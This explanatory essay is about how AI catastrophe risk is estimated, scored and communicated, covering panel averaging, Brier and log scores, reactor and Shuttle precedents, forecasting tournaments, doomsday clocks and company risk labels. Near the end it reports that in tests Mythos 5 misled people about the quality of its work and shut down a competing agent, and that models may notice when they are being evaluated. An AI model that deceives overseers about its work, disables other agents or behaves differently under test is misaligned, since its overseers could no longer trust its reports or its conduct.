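As with reference classes, the mean is defensible if any one of the panellists might be right and we can't tell which. But the most worried panellist's estimate accounts for 10 of the 12.2 percentage points. If she misread the question or exaggerated to get attention, the mean is badly wrong, so it works best after the panellists have discussed the question and cleared up misunderstandings.

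In a large survey without discussion, the median is safer because a few careless answers hardly affect it. However, it doesn't show how high the estimates in the upper half are, and in a small panel one person can change it fivefold, as the last row shows.

The geometric mean of odds suits panellists who have thought carefully about small probabilities, but not people who write "1 in 100 million" when they mean "very unlikely", because that one answer cuts the result to a sixth. In 2023, some AI researchers answered 0% and others 100%, and the geometric mean of odds is undefined when both answers are included.

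The choice of average changes the result twelvefold here, so the organiser should publish all five answers with the panellists' reasons. Readers can then see that two people put the risk at 0.1% or less, one put it at 50%, and nobody gave the mean of 12.2% as their answer. A confidence interval around the average is no substitute for the individual answers. Grace and colleagues point out that their interval narrowed in 2023 because more people took part, not because respondents agreed more.

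Close agreement can also mislead readers. Kauk asked 241 language models the AI Impacts extinction question, and the middle 90% of their answers were between 3.5% and 15.8%, with a median of 10%. About 18% of their explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters, so the models were probably repeating published human estimates to some extent. Counting them as 241 independent opinions would be a mistake, as would treating human experts as independent when they have all read the same few estimates.

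## Checking an estimate that cannot yet be scored

A panel can follow every rule for eliciting probabilities and still be badly wrong. Weather forecasters find out within a day whether it rained, but people who estimate the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 get no such feedback. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster's good record on other questions can't make up for this. We wouldn't believe someone who said, without evidence, that aliens would land within a year, even if that person had called many elections correctly, because predicting elections is too different from predicting aliens. Narayanan and Kapoor think extinction by AI is just as different from anything forecasters have shown they can predict.

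### Why scores barely register small probabilities

Forecasters often measure accuracy with the Brier score, which is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower scores are better. Suppose Carla gives a catastrophe next year a probability of 1 in 1,000 and Dev gives it 1 in 100,000. If the year passes without one, their scores are

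Carla: (0.001 − 0)² = 0.000001

Dev: (0.00001 − 0)² = 0.0000000001

Dev is ahead by about a millionth of a point. If Carla also gives 60% and Dev 70% to a party that goes on to win an election, they score 0.16 and 0.09, a gap of 0.07, which is 70,000 times as large. Their overall records will therefore depend almost entirely on questions like the election. Even if the catastrophe happens, their scores of 0.998 and 0.99998 will differ by only 0.002, although Carla thought it a hundred times as likely as Dev did.

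The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability given to what happened. Dev scores much lower than Carla if there is a catastrophe (−11.5 against −6.9), but their scores differ by only 0.001 if there is none.

Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event they are asked about. One reports it exactly, while the other never reports a probability below 1%. They calculate that we would need about a hundred million forecasts with the logarithmic score, or a trillion with the Brier score, to be 95% sure that the exact forecaster scores better.

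Those numbers are so large mainly because the two forecasters answer different questions, so luck in which questions each one gets hides the difference in skill. When both answer the same questions, a similar calculation for the Brier score gives about 80,000, or about 800 if every event has a true probability below 1%. An insurer could collect 800 forecasts of rare events such as factory fires and use them to test whether someone exaggerates risks of 1 in 200, but this wouldn't show whether they exaggerate the risk from AI.

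Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that scoring rules encourage high estimates, because the logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty to anyone who says 0% before an event that happens. But a forecaster who gives equal weight to 0.001% and 1% gets the best expected score by reporting their average, about 0.5%. That is the correct probability given her beliefs, so the rule gives her no reason to exaggerate.

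*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) answers such complaints by arguing that risk managers often have to work with imprecise and contested probabilities, since doing nothing is also a choice. This is a good reason to use an untested estimate when a decision can't wait, but it doesn't make the estimate more accurate. For evidence about accuracy, we can look at fields where people estimated the chance of a disaster and disasters later occurred.

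### Core melts since 1975

The US Atomic Energy Commission once relied on a poll of experts to estimate the probability of an accident in which a reactor's cooling, emergency cooling and containment all fail. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, the commission put it at around 1 in a million per reactor-year (one reactor running for one year) and admitted that nobody would ever know the exact figure.

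The NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), led by Norman Rasmussen of MIT, used fault trees and event trees to estimate that a reactor core would melt about once in 20,000 reactor-years. Plants of the type it studied had then run for about 200 reactor-years without a core melt. By the rule of three, that record could only rule out rates above about one melt in 67 reactor-years, so the much lower estimate depended almost entirely on the model.

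*Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (Sornette, Maillart and Kröger, 2012) counts three core-damage accidents worldwide: Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011. The count is five if the three damaged reactors at Fukushima are counted separately. Reactors had by then run for 10,000 to 15,000 reactor-years, so the observed rate was between 1 in 5,000 and 1 in 2,000 per reactor-year, four to ten times the 1975 estimate. If that estimate had been right for all of these reactors, the chance of three or more accidents would have been between 1% and 4%.

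However, Rasmussen's team studied only American water-cooled reactors, and Chernobyl had a very different Soviet design. The team expected 100 American reactors to have one core melt in about 200 years. At that rate, the chance of at least one melt in 50 years is 22%, and the United States has had one. The American record is therefore compatible with the estimate. Sornette and colleagues warn against drawing broad conclusions from so few accidents.

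Including smaller events provides more data. One list has 99 nuclear incidents and accidents from 1952 to 2009 that killed someone or cost more than $50,000. The costs follow a power law with an exponent of about 0.7. Compared with this record, the curves from the 1970s underestimate the frequency of events that cost more than $1 billion by a factor of about a hundred.

Part of that gap may come from comparing different costs. The list includes damage to the plant and lost production, which the 1975 study leaves out of property damage. Three Mile Island destroyed a reactor but released little radioactivity, so it would count as a costly accident on the list but not in the study. Even so, testing a model on smaller events is one of the best checks available, because it doesn't require waiting for a catastrophe.

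### Two Shuttles in 135 flights

The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the loss of the Space Shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. He found that estimates of the chance of losing a Shuttle on a flight ranged from about 1 in 100 among working engineers to 1 in 100,000 among NASA's managers. At the managers' rate, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for 274 years and expected to lose only one. It lost two in 135 flights, *Challenger* and then *Columbia* in 2003.

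| Event | Estimate | Record | Record ÷ estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core melt, per reactor-year | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 2,000 (worldwide, to 2012) | 4 to 10 |
| Shuttle loss per flight, managers | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 68 | about 1,500 |
| Shuttle loss per flight, engineers | 1 in 100 | 1 in 68 | 1.5 |

The chance of losing two or more Shuttles would have been about one in a million if the managers had been right, and 39% if the engineers had been.

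The early flights were probably more dangerous than even the engineers thought. In 2011, NASA analysts applied a later and more complete risk model to them and estimated a chance of loss of roughly 1 in 10 per flight. *Challenger* was lost on the 25th flight. At that rate, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row was only 8%, so either NASA was lucky or the 2011 estimate is somewhat high. But those 24 flights could never have justified the managers' confidence, because the 95% upper bound on the chance of loss was still 12% per flight.

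### What the estimates got wrong and right

In both fields, official estimates were too low, and the people responsible for them wanted the technology to look safe. The NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011), by the agency's historian, recounts that the Atomic Energy Commission promoted nuclear power and hoped the original study would convince the public it was safe. Reviewers led by the physicist Harold Lewis later praised the study's methods but called some calculations "indefensible" and criticised its summary for "soothing tones" that hid the uncertainty. The Shuttle managers' figure was worse, and it didn't come from a detailed model. *WASH-1400* (Bartel, 2016) explains that NASA had tried fault trees in the 1960s but began to abandon them because the results were so uncertain.

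The nuclear models also left out ways that several things can fail together. Sornette and colleagues note that analysts usually treated each reactor as a closed system in an ideal environment, although an earthquake or tsunami can affect several reactors at once. *Is Core Damage Frequency an Informative Risk Metric?* (2021) adds that the models assume the event that starts an accident is independent of the state of the plant's protections. At Fukushima, the tsunami both started the accident and disabled the backup power.

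Analysts also kept finding new ways an accident could happen. The 1975 study said it was unlikely to have missed an accident that would change the overall risk much. In a reassessment of five plants published in 1990, NRC analysts described types of failure discovered since then, including leaking seals on coolant pumps. They advised readers to view core-damage estimates below 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year "with caution".

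These examples don't prove that disaster estimates are usually too low. People study Three Mile Island and *Challenger* because something went wrong, and hardly anyone writes about a cautious estimate for a machine that never failed.

The nuclear models were better at identifying sources of danger. Rasmussen's team had identified small coolant leaks and operator mistakes as important causes of a meltdown, and both contributed to the accident at Three Mile Island. The NRC had withdrawn its endorsement of the study's summary only two months before the accident, but investigators of the accident called for more risk assessment.

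### Allowing for a flawed argument

A model gives the probability of a disaster on the assumption that the model is right. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how to include the chance that it isn't. Let *X* be the catastrophe and *A* the event that the argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a model puts a catastrophe at one in a billion. We think there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the model is wrong, and a 1% chance of catastrophe if it is. These numbers are invented, and they give

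0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.01 × 0.001 ≈ 0.00001

The probability is about 1 in 100,000, or 10,000 times the model's figure. Almost all of it comes from the second term, so lowering the model's figure further would barely change the total. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist said in a talk that the chance of a disaster at the Large Hadron Collider was below 1 in 10^40. Nobody can be that sure of an argument, so the listener's estimate should depend on how likely the argument is to be wrong.

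Ord and colleagues say an argument can fail in its theory, its model or its calculation. Lord Kelvin underestimated the age of the Earth because nobody yet knew about radioactivity, which was a failure of theory. In 1954, American physicists understood nuclear theory well, but their model of a hydrogen bomb left out one reaction, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because of a calculation error in which one program used imperial units and another used metric.

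A 1 in 1,000 chance of error is probably optimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all papers received as much scrutiny as those in top journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. They also discuss a safety argument for an earlier American collider, which put the danger below 2 in a billion per year. The argument had about 30 steps, so even if the chance of a mistake at each step was only 1 in 10,000, the chance of at least one mistake was 0.3%. The collider had run for five years before two researchers noticed that the argument ignored observer selection, the same problem as in the debate over the anthropic shadow. Their correction lowered the limit to one in a trillion, so the original conclusion still held despite the flaw.

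The chance of catastrophe if the argument fails is even harder to estimate, and the result depends heavily on it.

| Chance that the model is wrong | Risk if wrong: 0.1% | Risk if wrong: 1% | Risk if wrong: 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

Narayanan and Kapoor object that no model can be used to estimate the probability that it is wrong, so anyone who makes this correction has to guess. They are right, but leaving out the correction is a worse guess because it assumes the model can't be wrong.

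Ord and colleagues argue that the correction would not forbid everything, even though nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Without any plausible mechanism, they argue, *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy it, so the two dangers cancel out. They also apply the correction to their own paper. In their example, it raises an estimate from one in a billion to one in a million. A reader who thinks there is a 90% chance that they are mistaken should still raise the estimate to about one in 10 million.

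For AI, the correction matters most for very low estimates. The lowest estimate from Freitas-Groff's reference classes, which put most of the weight on threats such as asteroids, was 0.0007%. If there is a 10% chance that those classes are misleading and a 1% risk if they are (both numbers are invented), the estimate rises to 0.1%. The correction can raise or lower moderate estimates. With a 30% chance that Carlsmith's argument for 5% is flawed, the estimate falls to 3.8% if the risk in that case is 1%, and rises to 9.5% if it is 20%.

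### Substitutes for a score

Ord and colleagues consider independent repetition the most effective way to find errors. Two teams can receive the same definition of a catastrophe, work without contact and compare their results. In the debate over experiments that make influenza more dangerous, Beard and colleagues found that two analyses of the risk of a pandemic differed by more than seven orders of magnitude, although both used the same simple model. Reading only one of them would not have shown how much the result depended on the inputs. If two teams agree, the estimate is repeatable, but both may have left out the same things. It helps if they use different methods, or if one team tries to show that the danger is real while the other criticises its work.

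**Coherence checks.** A forecaster's answers to related questions have to fit together. Suppose she gives superhuman AI a 25% chance of arriving by 2050 and puts the risk of an AI catastrophe by then at 20% if it arrives and 1% if it doesn't. Her overall estimate should be

0.25 × 20% + 0.75 × 1% = 5.75%

If she had said 10%, at least one of the four numbers would be wrong. But coherent answers can still be inaccurate, since someone who gives every disaster a probability of zero will pass the check.

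The 2022 forecasting tournament paid participants partly for predicting other people's answers, a skill called intersubjective accuracy. The method assumes that if everyone is trying to find the truth, the best way to predict the others is to work out the right answer. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that it did as well as ordinary scoring in a test on the effects of Covid-19 policies, where forecasters had evidence to work with. For AI extinction, they doubt that more effort brings anyone closer to the truth. Participants who share a mistake can still score well because they predict one another's answers correctly. In a new tournament, they could also score well by copying the 2022 medians, which are now public.

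In *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, Clancy (2024) nevertheless treats the tournament's forecasts of biological catastrophes as the best available. He needs them to judge whether faster science does more good than harm, and the answer may depend on whether he believes the experts or the superforecasters. He calculates that the experts' forecasts imply a yearly extinction risk 140 times as high as the superforecasters' do. The tournament paid participants for predicting one another's forecasts, but this did not settle which group was right.

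Short-run questions can bear on a long-run estimate. As an example with invented numbers, suppose Ella gives even odds to a dangerous view, on which AI has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2050, and a safe view, on which it has a 1% chance. Her overall estimate is 10.5%. She then considers whether, by the end of 2028, an AI system will do more than $1 billion of damage against its operators' orders. She gives this a 30% chance if the dangerous view is right and a 5% chance if the safe view is right.

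The damage is six times as likely on the dangerous view, so if it occurs, her odds on that view move to 6 to 1 and her estimate rises to 17.3%. If it doesn't occur, her estimate falls to 9.1%. Weighted by their probabilities, the two results average to her current estimate of 10.5%, as they must if her answers are coherent.

Ella has to write down the 30% and 5% in advance, or she could explain away any outcome. The question is useful only because the chance of the damage differs between the two views. If it were 5% under both, she would learn nothing from the outcome about which is right. Nobody can check the 30% and 5% directly, but people who disagree about AI may find it easier to agree on them than on the chance of catastrophe.

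### The record on AI progress

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports on the 38 short-run questions from the 2022 tournament whose outcomes are known. Several concerned AI, and the institute gives detailed results for four. Three were about scores on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, and the fourth was about when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

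| Outcome | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (general knowledge) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters underestimated it more. But both expected hydrogen from renewable electricity to become much cheaper than it did, so they didn't underestimate new technology in general.

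If these four questions were independent, their outcomes would be about 65 times as likely under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters'. But all four depended on the rapid improvement of language models, so they are closer to one surprise than to four. Using each group's average probability, a single surprise favours the experts by a factor of about 2.5.

That factor applies to views about how fast AI improves, not to the chance that AI kills everyone, because someone can be right about the speed and wrong about the danger. But the superforecasters' estimates of extinction by AI were low partly because they expected slow progress. Their median rose from 0.38% to over 1.5% when they assumed that AI would match or transform human work by 2070, so superforecasters who now expect faster progress should raise their estimates. If the higher median was close to 1.5%, even superforecasters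 who were certain of that assumption would be at about half the AI experts' 3%, and something else must explain the rest of the gap.

Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Both did better than educated members of the public, but individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy considerably. This supports combining a panel's answers, at least on questions where its members don't all make the same mistake.

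The institute also found that the most accurate participants did not agree about long-run dangers. The correlations between short-run accuracy and estimates of existential risk were all close to zero, so a government can't use this record to decide whose p(doom) to believe. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's objection, although 38 questions over about three years are a small test.

More of the questions will have answers in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%. If he has, the experts will again have been closer on the speed of AI progress, and both groups will have several years of evidence about how such systems behave.

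## Choosing the unit in which to state the risk

After checking an estimate, an analyst has to choose a unit for it. The same estimate can sound frightening or negligible depending on the unit, and some units leave out information that a reader needs to make a decision.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 1% chance each year of an event that kills exactly 1,000 people, and that the chance would be 0.5% without AI. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that at most one such event happens in a year and that the chance stays the same from year to year.

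### One estimate in eight units

| Unit | Without AI | With AI | What a reader can't see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly probability | 0.5% | 1% | how quickly the risk adds up |
| Ten-year probability | 4.9% | 9.6% | which years are the most dangerous |
| Odds, for one year | 1 to 199 | 1 to 99 | the period, unless someone states it |
| Return period | 200 years | 100 years | how soon the event could happen |
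| Relative risk | | 2 times | whether the risk was large to begin with |
| Absolute increase, per year | | 0.5 percentage points | the starting risk |
| Expected deaths a year | 5 | 10 | whether people die one by one or all at once |
| One point on an exceedance curve | 0.5% at 1,000 deaths | 1% at 1,000 deaths | smaller and larger disasters |

A reader can convert between a yearly risk and a ten-year risk if the hazard is constant and the period is stated, although a campaigner might prefer to give the ten-year figure and a company the yearly one.

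Odds of 1 to 99 contain the same information as a probability of 1%, and they make it easier to take new evidence into account because an analyst can multiply them, as Ella did. But readers can easily mistake "1 to 4", which is a 20% chance, for "1 in 4", which is 25%. People also tend to leave out the time period when they state odds. Most people know odds from betting, where a race is over in minutes and nobody has to state a period. The risk from AI has no natural end date, so the period has to be stated.

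The return period is the average time between events. For a constant risk, it is 1 divided by the yearly probability. Engineers use it for floods, but it misleads people even there, because a "100-year event" sounds a century away. The chance of at least one such event passes 50% after 69 years and reaches 63% within 100 years. The unit is worse for AI, because the hazard may be changing. If the yearly chance starts at 1% and doubles every year, the formula still gives a return period of 100 years today, although the chance of an event within six years is 51%.

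Giving the probabilities with and without AI shows both how large the risk is and how much AI changes it. "AI doubles the risk" could describe a rise from one in a billion to two in a billion, and "AI adds half a percentage point" could describe a rise from 0% to 0.5% or from 50% to 50.5%. The doubling also holds only for short periods. Over a century, the risk in the example rises from 39% to 63%, which is 1.6 times. However, a ratio can be more reliable than the two probabilities behind it, as in the blackout example.

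Expected deaths are the probability multiplied by the death toll, here 1% of 1,000, or ten a year. A machine that kills ten people every year has the same expected toll, even though here nobody dies in 99 years out of 100. The unit is convenient for weighing costs. A safeguard that removed AI's whole contribution would save five lives a year on average, so at $50 million a year it would cost $10 million per life saved. But people who think extinction is worse than eight billion separate deaths need another unit as well.

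### The risk at every severity

An exceedance curve plots the yearly probability of harm at or above each level of severity. The example so far gives only one point on it, at 1,000 deaths. The next table adds two more invented points.

| Deaths, at least | Yearly chance without AI | Yearly chance with AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4% | 5% | 1.25 |
| 1,000 | 0.5% | 1% | 2 |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 10 |

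AI doubles the risk only at the middle severity threshold. It hardly changes the risk of the smaller disasters and makes the largest ones ten times as likely. An analyst who published only the middle row would miss this pattern, which is probably the most important thing about the risk.

The curve also contains the expected deaths, which equal the area under it. Suppose that disasters come in exactly these three sizes. With AI, there is a 4% chance of 100 deaths, a 0.9% chance of 1,000 and a 0.1% chance of 100,000:

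100 × 4% + 1,000 × 0.9% + 100,000 × 0.1% = 4 + 9 + 100 = 113

The same sum without AI gives about 18, so AI raises expected deaths sixfold. Nearly all of the 113 come from the disaster that is least likely and hardest to estimate.

The main drawback of the curve is that a smooth line makes both ends look equally well founded, when an analyst may have past cases for the left end but has to rely on judgement for the right. Drawing a range around the line, wider towards the right, solves this. The curve also doesn't fit in a headline, and it takes more work than a single number because forecasters have to estimate the probability separately at each threshold.

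### How the Bulletin sets the Doomsday Clock

A clock is easy to fit in a headline. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, which scientists from the American atomic bomb project founded in Chicago in 1945, introduced its Doomsday Clock in 1947, set at seven minutes to midnight. According to Mint's *What is the Doomsday clock?*, the physicist Eugene Rabinowitch, the Bulletin's editor, set the clock until his death in 1973, and then the Bulletin's leadership took over. Since 2008, the Science and Security Board, a panel of specialists in nuclear technology, climate science and security, has set it after consulting other specialists and the Bulletin's sponsors, who include eight Nobel laureates.

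In January 2026, the board of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists moved the Doomsday Clock from 89 to 85 seconds to midnight, the closest it has ever been. The board's reasons included nuclear tensions, climate change, failing cooperation between countries, and AI, which it said could be used by militaries, spread disinformation and help people create biological threats. The clock was still at 85 seconds in late September, according to *距“灭绝”仅85秒！末日时钟专家警告：AI就是这个时代的原子弹* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

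It is hard to find out what the Doomsday Clock's seconds measure, even though they look precise. Mint describes midnight as "total annihilation", while Live Science's *'Doomsday Clock' ticks 4 seconds closer to midnight* describes it as a man-made global catastrophe, which many people could survive. The clock began with nuclear war, and the Bulletin later added climate change, biotechnology and AI. Adding a danger can bring the clock closer to midnight even if no danger has got worse, so the 85 seconds of 2026 and the seven minutes of 1947 don't measure the same thing.

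The Doomsday Clock moves in both directions. Mawson (2026), in *‘AI helped push us to 85 seconds to midnight’*, counts 27 resets but, citing Wikipedia, 18 moves forward and eight back, which total 26, so at least one of these counts must be wrong. The clock was furthest from midnight in 1991, at 17 minutes, when the United States and the Soviet Union signed a major arms-control treaty. The 2026 setting of 85 seconds is one-twelfth of that, but the Bulletin doesn't claim that the danger was 12 times as great.

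### How IMD sets the AI Safety Clock

IMD modelled its AI Safety Clock on the Bulletin's. For the clock, IMD assesses AI's sophistication (how well it reasons and solves problems), autonomy (how far it acts without people) and execution (how much it can do in the physical world, including through infrastructure and weapons). IMD also considers regulation, and the clock's founder, Wade, says effective rules could slow or even reverse the clock.

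To follow these subjects, IMD monitors more than 1,000 websites and 3,470 news feeds through its own dashboard, adds manual research and combines the results with expert opinion. It argues that combining several independent people's assessments improves accuracy. That is often true, as the 2022 tournament's short-run questions showed. But in describing its method, IMD doesn't name the experts, give their individual assessments or explain how it weighs those assessments against the news feeds. It also gives no weights for the three dimensions. Its table of the first four readings describes each dimension with phrases such as "Early signs of agents" instead of scores.

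In the six months before March 2026, for example, the EU began enforcing its AI Act, while AI became more capable and armies used it more. Over that period, the clock moved two minutes closer to midnight. Without weights, nobody can tell whether it would have moved further if the EU had not begun enforcing the Act.

| Date | Minutes to midnight | Minutes moved per month since the last reading | A straight line from September 2024 reaches midnight in |
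|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | 29 | | |
| December 2024 | 26 | 1.0 | February 2027 |
| February 2025 | 24 | 1.0 | February 2027 |
| September 2025 | 20 | 0.6 | late 2027 |
| March 2026 | 18 | 0.3 | August 2028 |

IMD's project page still gave 18 minutes in early September 2026, and the school doesn't seem to have announced a later reading. In March, IMD wrote that the next move would probably depend on signals such as AI agents operating continuously across organisations, or AI models planning strategically and coordinating with each other. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, which seems relevant to these signals, but IMD still hadn't moved the clock. It may not have been due for an update, since the last two came after gaps of seven and six months.

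### What the minutes could mean

The last column of the table assumes the clock keeps moving at the same pace. By March 2026 it had moved 11 minutes in 18 months, so the remaining 18 minutes would take about 29 months. IMD rejects this use of its clock, which it calls a signal of trends, not a prediction of dates. The calculation is still a useful test because many people who see a hand moving towards midnight will wonder when it will arrive.

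The clock has only ever moved towards midnight, but the date it would reach midnight has moved later by about a year and a half. If the clock was still at 18 minutes at the end of September 2026, that date becomes roughly the end of 2029. In September 2025, IMD described its readings as evidence of an "accelerating pace of risk escalation", even though the clock was moving more slowly than in its first months. The four-minute move that month was the largest so far, but it covered seven months.

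The minutes needn't be equal, and each one might stand for more danger than the one before. The readings are compatible with that too. The time left shrank by 38% in the first 18 months, and if it keeps shrinking by 38% every 18 months, the clock will never reach midnight. IMD's announcements don't indicate which of these patterns to expect.

Comparing the two clocks is no more informative. A reading of 18 minutes to midnight would be the safest in the history of the Bulletin's clock, but it is the most dangerous so far on IMD's, whose dial runs only from 11 pm to midnight (IMD, 2024). Midnight also represents a catastrophe from any cause on the Bulletin's clock, but the point at which uncontrolled AI could be dangerous on IMD's.

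Neither organisation appears to have published a rule that links minutes to probability, although one would be easy to write. For example, an invented rule could set 30 minutes to midnight at a yearly risk of 0.1% and multiply the risk by ten for every ten minutes closer, so that midnight means 100%. The estimate at the start of this section would then put the clock at 20 minutes with AI and 23 minutes without it, and IMD's reading of 18 minutes would mean 1.6% a year. The Bulletin's 85 seconds would mean a 72% chance of catastrophe within a year, which the Bulletin surely doesn't believe. A published rule would let readers check whether an organisation believed its own clock setting, though publishing the percentage itself might be simpler.

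The Telegraph India's *Ticking Closer Towards Apocalypse* reports that some critics dismiss the Doomsday Clock as a stunt based on subjective assessments, and that others compare its repeated warnings to the boy who cried wolf. *The Doomsday Clock is a myth machine*, from the newsletter fasterplease, argues that the clock has followed the anxieties of an elite at least as closely as the danger. It moved away from midnight in the 1960s despite nuclear near misses, and towards midnight in the early 1980s in response to Ronald Reagan's rhetoric. The article also criticises the Bulletin for counting AI mainly as a threat and giving it little credit for reducing other risks, for example by helping to run cleaner power grids.

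The example of the 1960s isn't decisive, because the superpowers also showed signs of cooperation in that decade, and a board could reasonably have given those signs more weight than the near misses. But we can't tell whether the decision was good, since nobody published how much each kind of evidence should count.

The best defence of the clocks is that their makers never presented them as measurements, and a symbol can help start a discussion of a danger without measuring it precisely. Mint calls the Doomsday Clock a call to action rather than a prediction, and IMD says its own clock should "raise awareness, not alarm". When an interviewer asked Daniel Holz, who chairs the Bulletin's board, about estimates that AI has a 10% chance of causing extinction, he welcomed the fact that people worldwide could finally discuss such risks. 凤凰网 says that countries negotiated controls on nuclear weapons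 only after openly acknowledging the danger.

A clock can also show whether informed people think things are getting better or worse, which a government might want to know. This works only if the people setting the clock apply the same standard each time. The Bulletin has widened its list of dangers, and IMD has changed its description of midnight, so even the direction of either clock is uncertain evidence over long periods. The direction is more believable over a single year, with the same board and the same list.

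### "Very low" and "low"

At the launch of the AI Safety Clock, Wade also described the danger in words, as a move "from a time of medium risk to one of high risk". AI companies use similar words in system cards, which describe a new model's abilities and safety tests. In June 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 rated the model's alignment risk, the danger that it will act against its developer's intentions, as very low but higher than for earlier Sonnet models. In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 repeated the "very low" rating for Fable 5, its most capable public model, and reported no new concerning alignment properties in Opus 5.

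ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ* reports that Anthropic raised the rating one level to "low" three weeks later, on 14 August, in a report on its Mythos 5 model and an unreleased one called Model 2. In controlled tests, Mythos 5 had misled people about the quality of its work and shut down a competing AI agent.

The words "very low" and "low" alone don't show how much the risk rose. Suppose, for illustration, that "very low" means a yearly risk below 0.1% and "low" means 0.1% to 1%. A rise from 0.09% to 0.11% changes the label, while a ninetyfold rise from 0.001% to 0.09% doesn't. The risk may have risen within a single category like this before August. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, quotes Anthropic's assessment of that model as "very low, but higher than for models prior to Claude Mythos Preview". He argues that the true risk keeps rising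 as AI becomes more capable. In *Claude Opus 5*, he finds nearly the same wording in the July card. Anthropic had to add "but higher" because its scale had no word for a rise within a category.

It can also be unclear which risk a word describes. ITmedia applies the new rating to misalignment in general. SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) applies it to "smaller hazards", such as a model interfering with an organisation's systems, and puts catastrophic harm in another category. But the contents page of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists several claims about catastrophic harm under misalignment. Someone who relied on SC Media would conclude that the rise in the rating had nothing to do with catastrophes.

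Words are also hard to combine. One claim in the Risk Report is that severe misalignment running through a model's behaviour without anyone knowing is "very unlikely". Another is that catastrophic harm from such misalignment is "somewhat likely" to be mitigated. To estimate the chance that a model has this problem and that mitigation fails, we would multiply the two probabilities. A reader who takes "very unlikely" as 10% and "somewhat likely" as 55% gets

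10% × 45% = 4.5%

Another reader, who takes them as 0.1% and 70%, gets

0.1% × 30% = 0.03%

Both readings are invented, but neither is unreasonable, and the results differ by a factor of 150. A company can prevent such a gap by printing a numerical range beside each word.

In the same report, Anthropic raised its rating for chemical and biological weapons from "very low" to "low but not negligible", according to Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité*. Filters meant to block conversations about biological weapons had been off for 11 months, from May 2025, on platforms used by about 50,000 contractors. Anthropic later checked the 133 million exchanges and found no clearly worrying misuse, but it concluded that similar undetected faults had become more likely.

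Anthropic had therefore published its earlier "very low" rating in February 2026, while the filters were off. By August, the main change was in how much the company knew. A rating in any unit, including a probability, can change for this reason, so an analyst who revises a figure should say whether the danger has changed or only the evidence for it.

*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* argues that Anthropic's reassurance sometimes goes beyond its evidence. The "very low" rating relies on tests that may not measure what they are meant to. The model may also notice when it is being tested, and the AI judges closely resemble the model they assess. Publishing "0.05%" instead would not have fixed these problems. Words are a reasonable choice for a company that can't defend an exact number, but a wide range, such as 0.01% to 1%, is just as cautious, and readers can use it in calculations.

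### Choosing among the units

For most decisions, it is most useful to publish two exceedance curves, one with AI and one without, with a range around each. If there is room for only one measure, it should be the yearly probability of an event at a stated severity, with and without AI. Readers can calculate the odds, the relative increase (the doubling) and the absolute increase (the half a percentage point) from those two probabilities, but they can't recover the probabilities from either increase alone. A clock or a word can accompany the probabilities as a label.

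In the table, "testable" means that people could compare many such statements with what happened. They would need many because one event rarely proves a probability right or wrong.

| Unit | Testable afterwards | Comparable across risks | Able to fall | Honest about uncertainty | Useful for decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly probability | yes | yes, at the same severity | yes | only with a range | yes, for comparison with a limit |
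| Ten-year probability | yes, but slowly | yes, at the same severity and period | yes | only with a range | yes, for long-term plans |
| Odds | yes, if they have a period | yes, at the same severity and period | yes | only with a range | mainly for taking in new evidence |
| Return period | yes, if the hazard is constant | yes, at the same severity | yes, by getting longer | poor, because it sounds like a schedule | little, if the hazard is changing |
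| Relative risk | rarely, because nobody sees the world without AI | no, because baselines differ | yes | only with a range | only with the baseline |
| Absolute increase | rarely, for the same reason | yes, at the same severity and period | yes | only with a range | yes, for decisions about AI itself |
| Expected deaths | poorly, if disasters are rare | yes, for deaths | yes | poor, because one number covers very different disasters | yes, for weighing costs |
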